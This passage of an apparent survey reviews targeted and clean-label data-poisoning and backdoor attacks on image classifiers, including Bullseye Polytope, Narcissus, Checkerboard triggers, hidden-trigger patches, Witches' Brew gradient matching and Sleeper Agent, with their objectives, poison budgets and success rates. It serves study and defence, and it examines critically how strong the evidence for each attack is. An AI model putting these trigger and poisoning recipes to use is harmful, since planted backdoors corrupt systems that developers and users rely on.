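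Aghakhani and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on a result about functions of sets. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, such a function can depend on them only through the average of some transformation of each one. A trained classifier's output for the target is roughly such a function of the poison images, so an attacker who controls only the average should lose nothing. But the result guarantees only that a suitable transformation exists, and the pre-trained extractor may not be that transformation. Aghakhani and colleagues concede that this isn't a formal theorem about their attack, and the experiment with unequal weights is better support.

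Centring has limits too. Against a frozen extractor, raising the number of poison images from three to ten increased the success rate from 28% to 58%, but the objective barely fell, so the extra images weren't forming a better polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the attack mostly failed when the victim's training data had clean frogs very close to the target. The classifier then classified the target correctly, and often classified a few of the poison ships as frogs too. More poison images help because they can outnumber the clean frogs nearby.

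At a pixel limit of 0.01, victim models assigned 96% of the poison images to the intended class, but the attack succeeded only 4.5% of the time. Images that have hardly changed are easy to fit, but they don't surround the target in feature space. Success reached 40% at a limit of 0.05 and stayed near that level up to 0.3, so raising the limit beyond 0.05 makes the changes more visible but barely helps the attacker.

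### What the attacks cost

When Aghakhani and colleagues timed the attack's code, making five poison images took about 17 hours on one graphics card, and finding the weights took about 15 of those hours. Zhu and colleagues had expected that step to take little computation, since it involves only five numbers per surrogate, while each change to the images requires a gradient through every network.

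| Setting | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen extractor, 5 images, 4,000 rounds | 1,002 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Frozen extractor, 10 images, 800 rounds | 603 minutes | 7 minutes |
| End-to-end fine-tuning, 5 images, 1,500 rounds | 1,180 minutes | 15 minutes |

Some of this gap comes from the implementation. The older code checks after every small step whether the new weights are an improvement. Aghakhani and colleagues thought checking less often would speed it up, but left the code unchanged to avoid weakening the attack they were comparing against. Their own attack also succeeded more often, and its lead was larger against end-to-end fine-tuning than against a frozen feature extractor.

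Seventeen hours of computing is hardly an obstacle for an attacker with one target, but it is a much bigger problem for researchers, who may need thousands of attacks to estimate a success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left Convex Polytope out of *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* for this reason. One Convex Polytope attack took more than an hour on their hardware, compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope and 40 seconds for feature collision. As a result, there is less independent evidence on the attack than its prominence in the literature would suggest.

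### Later work

Xu and colleagues also found that an attack's success depends heavily on the choice of target. They trained many models on clean data and ranked test images by the models' confidence in the correct class during training. Among the images that every clean model classified correctly by the end of training, they attacked the 50 highest-ranked and the 50 lowest-ranked. With a frozen extractor that the attacker knew, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 94.7% of attacks on the low-ranked images and 49.8% of attacks on the high-ranked ones. Feature collision succeeded in 28.4% and 1.2%, respectively.

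Because the attacker and victim used the same feature extractor and the classifier was linear, Proposition 1 leaves only two explanations for the failures. Either the poison images did not quite surround the target, or the classifier failed to fit some of them. Both are more likely when the target is deep inside its own class. The average success rate over randomly chosen targets therefore overstates the risk to images that are easy to classify and understates the risk from an attacker who can choose a borderline image.

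In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly used Bullseye Polytope as a test case rather than trying to improve it. In *SAGE*'s tests on CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 95–100% of trials against an undefended victim. Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *PIFC-CLD*, designed a method specifically to trace Bullseye Polytope's poison images after a misclassification. People working on stronger triggerless attacks have largely moved to a different approach. For instance, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, cite both polytope attacks as forerunners but build on gradient matching, which tries to control how the poison images change the victim's weights during training instead of where those images lie in feature space.

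## Clean-label backdoors: correctly labelled images that teach a trigger

A clean-label backdoor attacker can put the trigger only on training images from the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that stamping a trigger on such images barely works by itself. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 after adding a black-and-white 3 × 3 pixel pattern to the corner of correctly labelled images. Even when they stamped 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes. About 75 stamped images were enough when the labels were false.

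False labels are easy to find, though. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute the loss on each of 50,000 training images, 100 of which were mislabelled poison images. They found about 20 of the poison images among the 300 images with the highest loss, or one in 15, compared with one in 500 in the whole set. The check misses the other 80, but a developer who sees several trucks labelled "bird", all with the same mark in the corner, has discovered the attack.

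### Why the model ignores the trigger

Turner and colleagues argue that the network can classify a stamped bird by its shape and colour, so learning the mark hardly reduces the loss. Training changes the weights most in response to images the network gets wrong.

Suppose a network decides whether a picture shows a bird from a score c + w, where c depends on the picture's content and w is added only when the trigger is present. The probability of "bird" is 1/(1 + e^−(c+w)), and each training step on a bird picture containing the trigger raises w in proportion to one minus that probability. A clear photograph of a bird might have c = 5. With w at 0, the probability is 0.993, so the step is proportional to 0.007 and w hardly changes.

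If the attacker alters the photograph so that c falls to −2, the probability drops to 0.12 and the step is more than a hundred times larger. To reach a probability of 99%, w has to rise to about 6.6. A truck with c = −5 then scores 1.6 when it carries the trigger, and the network classifies it as a bird. (A real network could also learn to recognise the altered content, which this example leaves out.)

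### Making the image harder to classify

Turner and colleagues lowered c in two ways. The first uses a generative adversarial network, a network G that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. For a picture from the intended class and one from another class, they searched for the lists z₁ and z₂ from which G best reproduces each. They then generated a picture from a mixture of the two:

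x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)

With τ at 0.2, a frog mixed with a horse still looks like a frog. (The printed formula reverses the two weights, but the paper's example pictures fit the order used here.) The researchers then stamped the trigger on the mixed image and kept the label "frog".

The second way borrows from evasion attacks. Starting from a training picture x with label y, they searched for the nearby picture x′ on which an independently trained network has the highest loss:

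maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 300

The limit applies to the Euclidean distance between the two pictures' pixel values. If the change were spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, each value could change by about 5.4 out of 255, but the change can also be concentrated in one place. Turner and colleagues inspected pictures made within these limits and judged that all still matched their labels.

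With this second method and 75 poison images, the attack success rate passed 50% for half the classes. The networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't visibly change, except when Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class. The network then relied so completely on the trigger that it misclassified images of that class whenever the trigger was missing.

Adversarial perturbation worked better than the generative model, and Turner and colleagues suspected this was because generated pictures are blurry. A blurry picture has few features of any class, so the network can fit it with only a weak link to the trigger. In the toy example, a blank picture has c = 0, so w needs to reach only 4.6, and the truck with the trigger scores −0.4 and is still classified as a truck. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh. They checked this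 by adding random noise to the poison images instead. A little noise generally strengthened the attack, but heavy noise made it ineffective.

They also tracked the loss on 300 poison images of automobiles during training. The loss was no higher than on clean images when the trigger was present, but without the trigger it stayed high until the end, so the network had not learned to recognise the images by their content. This is good evidence for the explanation, because adversarial training shows that networks can learn such images by their content when there is no trigger.

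### A fainter trigger that survives cropping

A solid black-and-white corner is conspicuous even under a correct label. Turner and colleagues made it fainter by adding a fixed amount to the image's pixels where the pattern is white and subtracting it where the pattern is black. With "dog" as the intended class and amounts of 16, 32 or 64 out of 255, 75 poison images were no longer enough for the attack to work, but 300 were.

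Data augmentation is a bigger obstacle. Developers often train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, which can move the corner mark or cut it off. This made the original trigger almost useless. Placing mirrored copies of the mark in all four corners solved the problem, since flips leave the pattern unchanged and small crops can't remove it all. The attack then worked better with augmentation than it had without it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the varied copies are harder to classify by content, which makes the trigger more useful.

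The full attack, with faint marks in four corners, needed about 300 poison images (6% of the class and 0.6% of the training set). Although the training marks are faint, the attacker can use a solid mark at test time. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded on more than 20% of test images, the solid one succeeded on nearly all of them. The success rate of this kind of attack therefore depends heavily on how visible the attacker can make the trigger once the model is in use.

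In these experiments the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure and has similar data. Turner and colleagues also tried two weaker attackers, both of whom used CINIC-10, a different dataset with the same ten classes:

- An attacker without a generative model blended the pixels of each training picture with those of a CINIC-10 picture. The attack was generally weaker than with the generative model but beat plain stamping.
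- Another attacker computed the perturbations on a network with a very different architecture, trained on 50,000 CINIC-10 pictures. Success fell, but it stayed well above that of plain stamping.

Neither attacker needed the victim's own data, but both needed pictures of every class.

### Pictures that are hard already

An attacker can also look for training pictures that are already difficult. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used a pre-trained network to measure how far each picture lies from its nearest neighbours in the same class, and stamped the trigger on the most isolated ones. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the intended class (250 images) poisoned, a plain patch trigger succeeded 31% of the time when the pictures to poison were chosen at random and 86–90% of the time when they were the isolated ones, depending on the pre-trained network.

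Only the choice of pictures changed, so this separates the effect of difficulty from that of adversarial perturbation. In a second test, with a faint striped trigger and a fixed number of poison images, success also rose as Nguyen and colleagues moved from easy pictures to hard ones. Their results also suggest that plain stamping isn't always as weak as Turner and colleagues found. When they poisoned a randomly chosen fifth of the class, it succeeded 78% of the time, so the outcome depends on the patch, the class and the training settings.

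### Triggers that resemble the class

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, left the content of the pictures alone and designed the trigger instead. They searched for the pattern δ which, when added to pictures of the intended class t, makes a surrogate model f most confident that they belong to it:

minimise Σ L(f(x + δ), t), with every entry of δ between −16/255 and 16/255

The sum runs over the attacker's images of the target class. The idea is that the victim's network will learn that class's features anyway, so a trigger made from them needs few poison images. In the toy example, w starts above 0.

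The attacker needs examples of the intended class and some related public images, but nothing from the victim's other classes. To attack a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zeng and colleagues trained a surrogate model on Tiny-ImageNet, whose classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's, and briefly fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10's bird images. They used the surrogate to create a trigger and added it to 25 bird images, 0.05% of the training data. The victim's network, trained from scratch with ordinary augmentation, classified 97% of other images with the trigger as birds.

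On PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 celebrities, three altered images gave a success rate of 99.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 50 altered images gave 86%. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, since success stayed between 82% and 100% across nine pairings of surrogate and victim networks on CIFAR-10. Each of these rates is an average of three runs, and the main results cover only one target class per dataset.

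The attack seems to depend on poisoned training data, because Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of only 0.44% for a model trained on clean CIFAR-10 data. If the pattern, which is designed to look like birds to a network, also fooled clean models, this would be an evasion attack.

Zeng and colleagues limit the trigger to 16/255 in the training images but triple it to 48/255 at test time, which makes it easier to see. They argue that people check test pictures less carefully than training data, because the system often has to respond at once. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested Zeng and colleagues' attack with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. The attack succeeded 92% of the time as designed, but only 50% when the trigger also had to stay within 16/255 at test time. The same restriction hurt Turner and colleagues' attack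 even more.

### A trigger from a formula

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, use no surrogate model at all. Their trigger makes alternate pixels slightly brighter and slightly darker, like the squares of a chessboard. They derived it by asking which fixed pattern would stand out most from the ordinary variation between photographs. Their measure is the squared shift that the pattern causes in the average picture, divided by the natural variance, along the direction that separates clean and altered pictures best. For a pattern δ of strength α, this equals

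½ α² δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ is the matrix that records how pixel values vary together.

If two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, brightening both by one unit gives δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 2/1.9, or about 1.05. Brightening one and darkening the other by one unit gives 2/0.1, or 20. The second change is far more unusual, even though each pixel changes by the same amount, because neighbouring pixels seldom differ much in brightness.

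The attacker doesn't know Σ, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. They restrict the pattern to brightness, the same in all three colour channels, and give each pixel a value gᵢ between −1 and 1. The best pattern is then the one that maximises

λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, and λ and β are positive constants. No squared difference can exceed 4, and a checkerboard reaches 4 for every pair at once. It and its negative are therefore the only solutions, whatever the constants are.

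On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues added this pattern to 20 pictures at a strength of 10/255. At the same strength, the trigger succeeded on 95.7% of test pictures, averaged over five runs. With a single poison image, it succeeded on 74%. The success rate was above 90% whichever of the ten classes was the intended one. Making the poison images took less than a tenth of a second, while most of the optimised attacks they timed took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds.

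Success was harder to achieve on ImageNet. With 100 classes and 224 × 224-pixel images, the attack needed a strength of 16/255 and 520 poison images to succeed 84% of the time. Those images made up 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the intended class. With 460 poison images, the success rate fell to 59%. Two transformers, a newer type of network, were also less vulnerable than the older convolutional networks. With 20 poison images on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 50% of the time against one and 36% against the other.

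The attack also depends on the fine pattern reaching the network intact. Yang and colleagues apply the pattern to pictures at the size used for training. If an attacker instead posts a large photograph online, a developer who shrinks it will probably average neighbouring pixels, which would cancel out the bright and dark ones. Strong blurring reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to below 1%, although larger squares and five times as many poison images restored much of it.

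| | Turner and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures the attacker needs | All classes, or similar data | The intended class and related public pictures | Only the pictures to be altered |
| Surrogate model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change to training pictures | Perturbation of up to 300 in total, plus corner marks | Up to 16/255 per pixel value | Up to 10/255 per pixel value |
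| Trigger at test time | Faint or solid corner marks | 48/255 across the picture | 10/255 across the picture |
| CIFAR-10 result | 75 images: over 50% for half the classes, with solid marks | 25 images: 97% for birds | 20 images: 96% |

### Which explanation is right?

The hard-example and class-feature explanations imply opposite changes to a poison image. Turner and colleagues alter the image so that a clean model becomes less confident in its label, while Zeng and colleagues' Narcissus trigger makes a surrogate model more confident. Difficulty helps, as Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows, but it can't be necessary. If a network learned triggers only from images it would otherwise misclassify, Narcissus should be one of the least effective attacks.

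The evidence that Narcissus works because its trigger resembles the class is weaker. Zeng and colleagues also tried a surrogate trained only on the public pictures, which contained no images of the intended class, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time. Five rounds of fine-tuning on the intended class raised this to 97%, but ten rounds brought it back to 86%. With three runs per setting, part of that difference may be chance. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture may be easy to learn for reasons that have little to do with the class.

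Results with the checkerboard pattern make this more plausible. Yang and colleagues chose their poison images at random and did nothing to make them harder to classify. The pattern doesn't resemble any class, since clean models output the intended class for at most 5% of pictures with it. The networks still learned the pattern, apparently because it is the same in every poison image and rare in ordinary photographs.

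Yang and colleagues' own theory doesn't fully explain which patterns work, however. They compared several at the same strength, each on 20 CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% |
| Optimised for measured pixel statistics, colours free to differ | 10% |
| Optimised for measured pixel statistics, brightness only | 93% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58% |
| Vertical stripes | 84% |
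| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 squares | 34% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 96% |

The pattern with free colours should stand out most by their measure, because the optimisation had the most options, but it was among the worst. The search for it was approximate and may have missed the optimum. Horizontal and vertical stripes score the same on a square picture in their simplified model, yet their results differ by 26 percentage points. Standing out from natural variation may be part of the explanation, but much of the effect comes from restricting the pattern to brightness, and that restriction doesn't follow from the formula.

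Yu and colleagues offer a more general theory. They prove an upper bound on how often a trigger fails on new pictures, based on the network's loss on the poisoned training data. The bound is small if the trigger meets three conditions:

- It makes a clean model misclassify pictures of the intended class.
- It is similar for pictures of different classes.
- The change that poisoning makes to the network's output is about the same for the trigger alone as for a picture with the trigger. Yu and colleagues show that a "shortcut" can ensure this, meaning a pattern so simple that a linear classifier can use it to tell altered pictures from clean ones.

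The first condition is close to the hard-example explanation, and the third requires the trigger to be an easy cue. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned and pixel changes limited to 16/255, adversarial noise succeeded 22% of the time and shortcut noise 30%. A trigger with shortcut noise in the top left corner and adversarial noise everywhere else succeeded 93% of the time. This suggests that the two properties reinforce each other, at least when the changes are small. However, the attacker has to compute new noise for every test image, and that noise would make a clean model misclassify most of them anyway, so the backdoor's contribution is to steer the errors toward the intended class.

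These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Narcissus seems to violate the first, because its trigger is designed to make pictures of the intended class easier to recognise, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. The experiments fit a looser explanation, that a network learns the trigger when it is an easier cue than the picture's content. An attacker can arrange this by making the content harder to use or the trigger easier to learn.

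### Generated training data

Developers with few photographs sometimes use an image generator to make more. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied an attacker who poisons these generated pictures. They made four new pictures from each original in six small datasets. They limited three of the datasets to 100 originals per class, so poisoning 20% of the intended class meant altering about 100 of 500 pictures.

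Most existing attacks became weaker when they poisoned generated images instead of the original photographs. The average success rate of COMBAT, which trains a network to produce triggers, fell from 23% to 8%, and that of Narcissus fell from 25% to 18%. These attacks already had low success rates on the photographs, where Xiang and colleagues had tuned them to be invisible, so the drop is weak evidence about stronger versions.

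Xiang and colleagues then added the trigger while the image was being generated. Their image generator, Stable Diffusion, starts from a noisy internal representation z of a picture and removes the noise in steps. Partway through, they replaced z with (1 + w)z + b, where w and b are the same for every poison image, and let the remaining steps smooth over the change. They chose w and b to make a surrogate classifier output the intended class. The attack succeeded 72% of the time on average, ranging from 40% on a dataset with 196 types of car to 98% on the CIFAR-10 subset. Twenty people did no better than chance at picking the poisoned picture out of five, which is stronger evidence that the poison images look clean than the inventors' own inspection.

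Their explanation is less convincing. They cite Yu and colleagues' first condition and argue that pixel triggers fail on generated pictures because a clean model stays too confident in the correct class. That confidence rose from 0.33 to 0.45 on one dataset. On a dataset of pets, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18% to 4%. Their own trigger also fits the explanation poorly, because they trained it to raise a surrogate's confidence in the intended class.

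The attacker in this scenario has to control the generation process or supply its output, and 20% of a class is a large share. A company that sells synthetic training data could do this, but not a stranger who posts a few pictures online.

### Are clean-label backdoors still weak?

On CIFAR-10, keeping the labels correct no longer requires many more poison images, though that was a reasonable belief in 2019. Yang and colleagues need only 20 correctly labelled images and a trigger that takes a few lines of code, whereas Turner and colleagues needed 75 images with false labels. An attacker no longer needs a surrogate model or much skill, which matters more for the threat than a few extra percentage points of attack success.

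The evidence for larger images is much less alarming. Yang and colleagues' attack on ImageNet images weakened quickly when less than 40% of a class was altered, and an attacker who can alter 40% of a class is a major supplier of data. Researchers quote low percentages for the whole training set, but a clean-label attacker can poison only one class, so the share of that class is much higher. Reports should give the poisoned share of both the class and the whole training set. Yasur and colleagues propose a standard reporting format to make results comparable across papers.

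Small changes in the settings can also make a successful attack fail. When Yang and colleagues ran Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 20 poison images and a limit of 10/255, it succeeded 0.5% of the time, and 1% with the trigger strengthened by half. Zeng and colleagues had reported 97% with 25 images, a limit of 16/255 and a tripled trigger. The tighter settings may account for the whole gap, or the two implementations may differ. Either way, a developer can't infer from the 97% that an attacker under slightly tighter limits would do nearly as well.

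All these attacks leave the trigger in the training images, where a developer might find it. In a second group of clean-label backdoors, which Yasur and colleagues class separately, the poison images don't contain the trigger.

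## Hidden triggers and gradient matching

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) combined feature collision with a backdoor in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. Their trigger is a small coloured patch that never appears in the training data. Each poison image looks like an ordinary picture of the intended class and has the right label, but its features nearly match those of a source-class picture with the patch pasted on. At test time the attacker pastes the patch on new source-class pictures, and the model often outputs the intended class.

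### Colliding with patched pictures

Let f be the feature extractor, b a base image from the intended class and s̃ a source-class picture with the patch on it. The poison image is the z that minimises

‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with every pixel of z within ε of b

The hidden-trigger attack uses Shafahi and colleagues' objective, but replaces the target image with a patched picture and the penalty with a fixed limit on pixel changes.

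A toy example with two features shows how the classifier learns to respond to a patch it has never seen. Suppose the first feature depends on what the image shows and the second on whether the patch is present. Source-class images lie at (0, 0), images of the intended class at (4, 0) and patched source-class images at (0, 3). A classifier trained on clean data puts its boundary where the first feature is 2, so the patch doesn't change how it classifies an image. The poison images also lie at (0, 3) but have the intended class's label, so training has to tilt the boundary, for example to the line where the two features add up to 2. Clean images of the two classes have sums of 0 and 4, so they are still classified correctly. A patched source-class image has a sum of 3, so it is now classified as the intended class.

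A single poison image made this way might work only for one source picture with the patch in one position. To reach new pictures, the attacker needs poison images that cover the whole cloud of patched pictures in feature space. Saha and colleagues start from K base images and repeat four steps:

1. Draw K source-class pictures at random and paste the patch on each at a random position.
2. Pair each poison image with the nearest patched picture in feature space that no other poison image has taken.
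3. Change all the poison images by one gradient step that reduces the sum of the squared distances within the pairs.
4. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its base image back to the limit.

Each patched picture is paired with only one poison image, so the poison images can't all cluster around the same few patched pictures. Making 100 poison images took about five minutes on one graphics card.

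### Results against a frozen extractor

In their main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained a new last layer on a frozen AlexNet for each of ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. The training data had 800 clean pictures per class, plus 100 poison images in the intended class. They count this as 12.5% of the class, although it is 11% once the poison images are included. Poisoning could change each pixel value by at most 16/255, the patch covered less than 2% of the picture, and the attacker knew the feature extractor.

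Models trained on clean data classified 98.7% of patched source-class pictures correctly. With the poison images in the training data, this fell to 43.7%, while accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

The pixel limit made little difference, since accuracy on patched pictures was still only 46.0% at 8/255. The number of poison images mattered more, with accuracy falling from 60.5% with 50 poison images to 21.4% with 400. Doubling the patch's width brought accuracy down to 11.8%, but a patch that large may cover the object, and Saha and colleagues report no figure for a clean model with the same patch.

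They also ran the BadNets attack, which uses mislabelled pictures with the patch visible. With 100 poison images, accuracy on patched pictures fell to 42.4%, almost the same as with hidden triggers. An attacker who knows the frozen extractor can therefore use correct labels and hide the trigger with almost no loss of effectiveness.

### Lost accuracy and chosen errors

In a two-class task, every misclassified source-class picture ends up in the attacker's intended class, so an accuracy of 43.7% means an attack success rate of 56.3%, slightly better than chance. With more classes, the drop in accuracy can overstate the attack's success because it includes errors the attacker didn't intend. If the attacker wanted a bus to be classified as a "hummingbird", for example, the drop would also include buses misclassified as trains, lorries or buildings.

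For larger tasks, Saha and colleagues therefore measured how often the model put patched pictures in the intended class. With 20 classes and 400 poison images, it did so for 69.3% of patched source-class pictures. When the patch had to work on pictures of any class, the rate fell to 30.7%, compared with 5% by chance. With 1,000 classes and one source class, the success rate was 36% with 400 poison images and 63% with 1,000.

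The 36% is better evidence that the trigger works than the 56% from the two-class task, even though it is lower. If the trigger merely caused errors, a 1,000-class model would almost never output the one class the attacker had chosen. However, the attacker needs a lot of images. In the 20-class task, the intended class contained 400 poison images and about 1,100 clean ones, so more than a quarter of it was poisoned.

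### Why matching features fails from scratch

The attack weakens as the victim retrains more layers. Saha and colleagues made poison images that collided with patched pictures at AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Accuracy on patched pictures rose from 50.4% when the victim retrained only the final layer to 64.6% when the victim retrained the final three. The convolutional layers stayed frozen in both cases, so the collision remained intact even though the attack weakened.

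*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested the hidden-trigger attack on models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. With 500 poison images, it succeeded 3.5% of the time on a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. The paper also describes the original attack as effective only on hand-selected pairs of classes, but Saha and colleagues found that accuracy on patched images fell about as far for random pairs (to 43.7%) as for hand-picked ones (to 42.8%). The attack is instead limited by its reliance on a frozen feature extractor that the attacker knows.

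As in Shafahi and colleagues' end-to-end test, training groups a poison image with the rest of its labelled class. Training from scratch is even harder for the attacker because the victim's weights are random at first, so there is no collision even at the start.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) tested feature-based attacks on single target images in the same setting, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. On a small six-layer network, feature collision succeeded 52.5% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 78.8%. On a ResNet-18, their success rates were 1.3% and 3.8%. The ResNet-18 test also allowed smaller pixel changes (up to 16/255 instead of 32/255), so the deeper network may not be the only reason for the drop.

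### Two nested problems

A more direct approach is to ask how the poison images will change the weights the victim ends up with. Let θ be the network's weights and Δ the changes to the poison images. Let L_adv(θ), the adversarial loss, be the loss that the network would have on the target image if that image had the intended class as its label. The attacker wants to

minimise L_adv(θ(Δ)), where θ(Δ) minimises the training loss on the poisoned data

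The attacker must solve a minimisation problem that contains another one, the victim's training. To calculate how a pixel affects the outer objective, the attacker would have to differentiate through the entire training run, which is infeasible for a deep network.

*MetaPoison*, by Huang and colleagues, was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. It simulates two training steps and computes how each pixel change would affect the adversarial loss after them. It averages over 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training to avoid depending on any one stage. Geiping and colleagues estimated that the attack required about 8,900 passes through the training data. Their victim models trained for 40 passes, so one attack took as much computation as more than 200 ordinary training runs.

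### Deriving gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues found a much cheaper approximation. At each training step the victim moves the weights against the gradient of the training loss:

θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ)

where α is the step size. For a small step, the adversarial loss changes to approximately

L_adv(θ′) ≈ L_adv(θ) − α ∇L_adv(θ) · ∇L_train(θ)

The victim's own training step therefore reduces the adversarial loss whenever the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. An attacker who could add the target image under the wrong label would contribute exactly ∇L_adv. Under the clean-label rule, the attacker can instead alter correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. This gives the objective

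minimise 1 − cos(∇L_adv(θ), Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and i runs over the poison images. Each gradient is with respect to the network's weights. Geiping and colleagues match only direction because gradients change too much in length during training.

Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient of the adversarial loss is (3, 4). If the clean images contribute a gradient of (2, −2), the dot product of the two gradients is 6 − 8 = −2, and a training step of size 0.01 raises the adversarial loss by 0.02. Adding poison images that contribute (0.6, 0.8) changes the training gradient to (2.6, −1.2). The dot product is now 7.8 − 4.8 = 3, so the same size step lowers the adversarial loss by 0.03. Poison images can therefore lower the adversarial loss without dominating training, as long as they make this dot product positive.

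Gradient matching is closely related to the feature-space attacks. In the last layer of a two-class model, an image with features z and the intended class as its label contributes the gradient −(1 − p)z, where p is the probability the model gives that class. Matching gradients in this layer alone therefore makes a weighted sum of the poison images' features point in the same direction as the target's features, much as in Bullseye Polytope. But the full objective includes the weights of every earlier layer, so it also accounts for how the poison images will change the feature extractor.

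### What the theory guarantees

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the training gradient stays aligned with the adversarial gradient and the victim's steps are small enough, every step lowers the adversarial loss. (The printed proposition gives the limit on step size with a ratio of gradient lengths upside down, but the proof has it the right way round.)

The guarantee does not ensure that the attack succeeds, because training could settle where the adversarial loss has stopped falling but the network still classifies the target image correctly. The proof also assumes that the gradient of the whole training loss is aligned at nearly every step. The attacker can align only the poison images' contribution to that gradient, and does so for the weights of one fully trained clean network, while the victim's network passes through many other weights during training.

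Measurements taken during training provide better support. Geiping and colleagues tracked the angle between the two gradients in a clean ResNet-18 and a poisoned one. After the early part of training, the clean network's steps increased the adversarial loss, as expected of a network learning to classify the target correctly. In the poisoned network, the two gradients stayed positively aligned throughout.

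### Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The attacker takes one clean network and some images from the intended class, adds small random changes to the images, and refines those changes over 250 gradient steps. The attacker repeats this from eight random starts and keeps the set with the best alignment. At every step, the algorithm computes the gradients on randomly shifted, cropped and flipped copies of the images. When the attacker didn't use such copies, the attack succeeded every time against victims that trained without them, but only 32.5% of the time against victims that trained with them. Using the copies in the attack raised the second figure to 91%.

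In the CIFAR-10 tests where the feature-based attacks performed very poorly, gradient matching succeeded 86% of the time on the small network and 90% on the ResNet-18. *MetaPoison* reached 35% and 42.5% on the same networks, though Geiping and colleagues point out that its inventors had tuned it for a lower limit on pixel changes combined with a change of colours.

The attack also takes little enough computing to be practical on ImageNet. Poisoning the dataset took less than four hours on a graphics card, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for *MetaPoison*. The attacker can use a public pre-trained ImageNet classifier instead of training one. With 0.05% of the training set altered by at most 8/255 per pixel, 80% of attacks succeeded against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

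That result covers ten target images with one victim model each, so 80% means eight successes, and the standard error is about 13 percentage points. All the poison images come from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so 0.05% of the training set is about half of an average class. The attacker also knew the victim's architecture, and the attack was less reliable when the architecture was unfamiliar.

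Xu and colleagues have since tested gradient matching on a much larger scale, using CIFAR-10. They tried to get each of 100 airplane photographs misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and tested every attack on eight victim models. The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks were near the average. In 59% of the 900 combinations the attack worked on all eight models, and in 17% it worked on three or fewer.

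As with Bullseye Polytope, much of this spread depends on how easy the image is to classify. The success rate was 47% for the 50 airplanes that clean models most consistently classified correctly during training, and 94% for the 50 they classified correctly least consistently. The 94% may overstate the attack's effect, because clean models already assign some of those images to the intended class, and it isn't clear whether the figure excludes such cases. Over all ten classes, a clean model already output the intended class in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations.

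A large budget can also make hard targets seem as vulnerable as easy ones. For photographs of dogs, attacks with 500 poison images succeeded 96% of the time on the most consistently classified images and 99% of the time on the least consistently classified. With 50 poison images, the rates were 26% and 66%. Most published results use the larger budget, at which the attack works on nearly any dog photograph.

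As of late 2026, researchers still use gradient matching as a standard attack, and *SAGE* tests its defence on it.

### Sleeper Agent

Souri and colleagues used gradient matching to plant a hidden trigger in a network trained from scratch. They replaced the adversarial loss on one target image with the average loss over many source-class pictures that carry the patch:

L_adv(θ) = average of L(F(x + patch; θ), intended class) over source-class pictures x

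where F is the network. The attacker then alters images of the intended class so that their gradient lines up with the gradient of this loss. As in Saha and colleagues' attack, the patch never appears in the training data.

Gradient matching alone was not enough, since the trigger has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen. Souri and colleagues therefore chose to alter the images with the longest gradients, because these move the weights further. They also retrained the surrogate on the poisoned data four times while making the poison images. Without retraining, the attacker would tune the images to a network trained only on clean data, but the victim's network will train on the poison images too.

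| How Souri and colleagues made the poison images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch always in one corner | 19% |
| Patch at random positions | 34% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59% |
| Random positions and selected images | 63% |
| Random positions, retraining and selected images | 85% |

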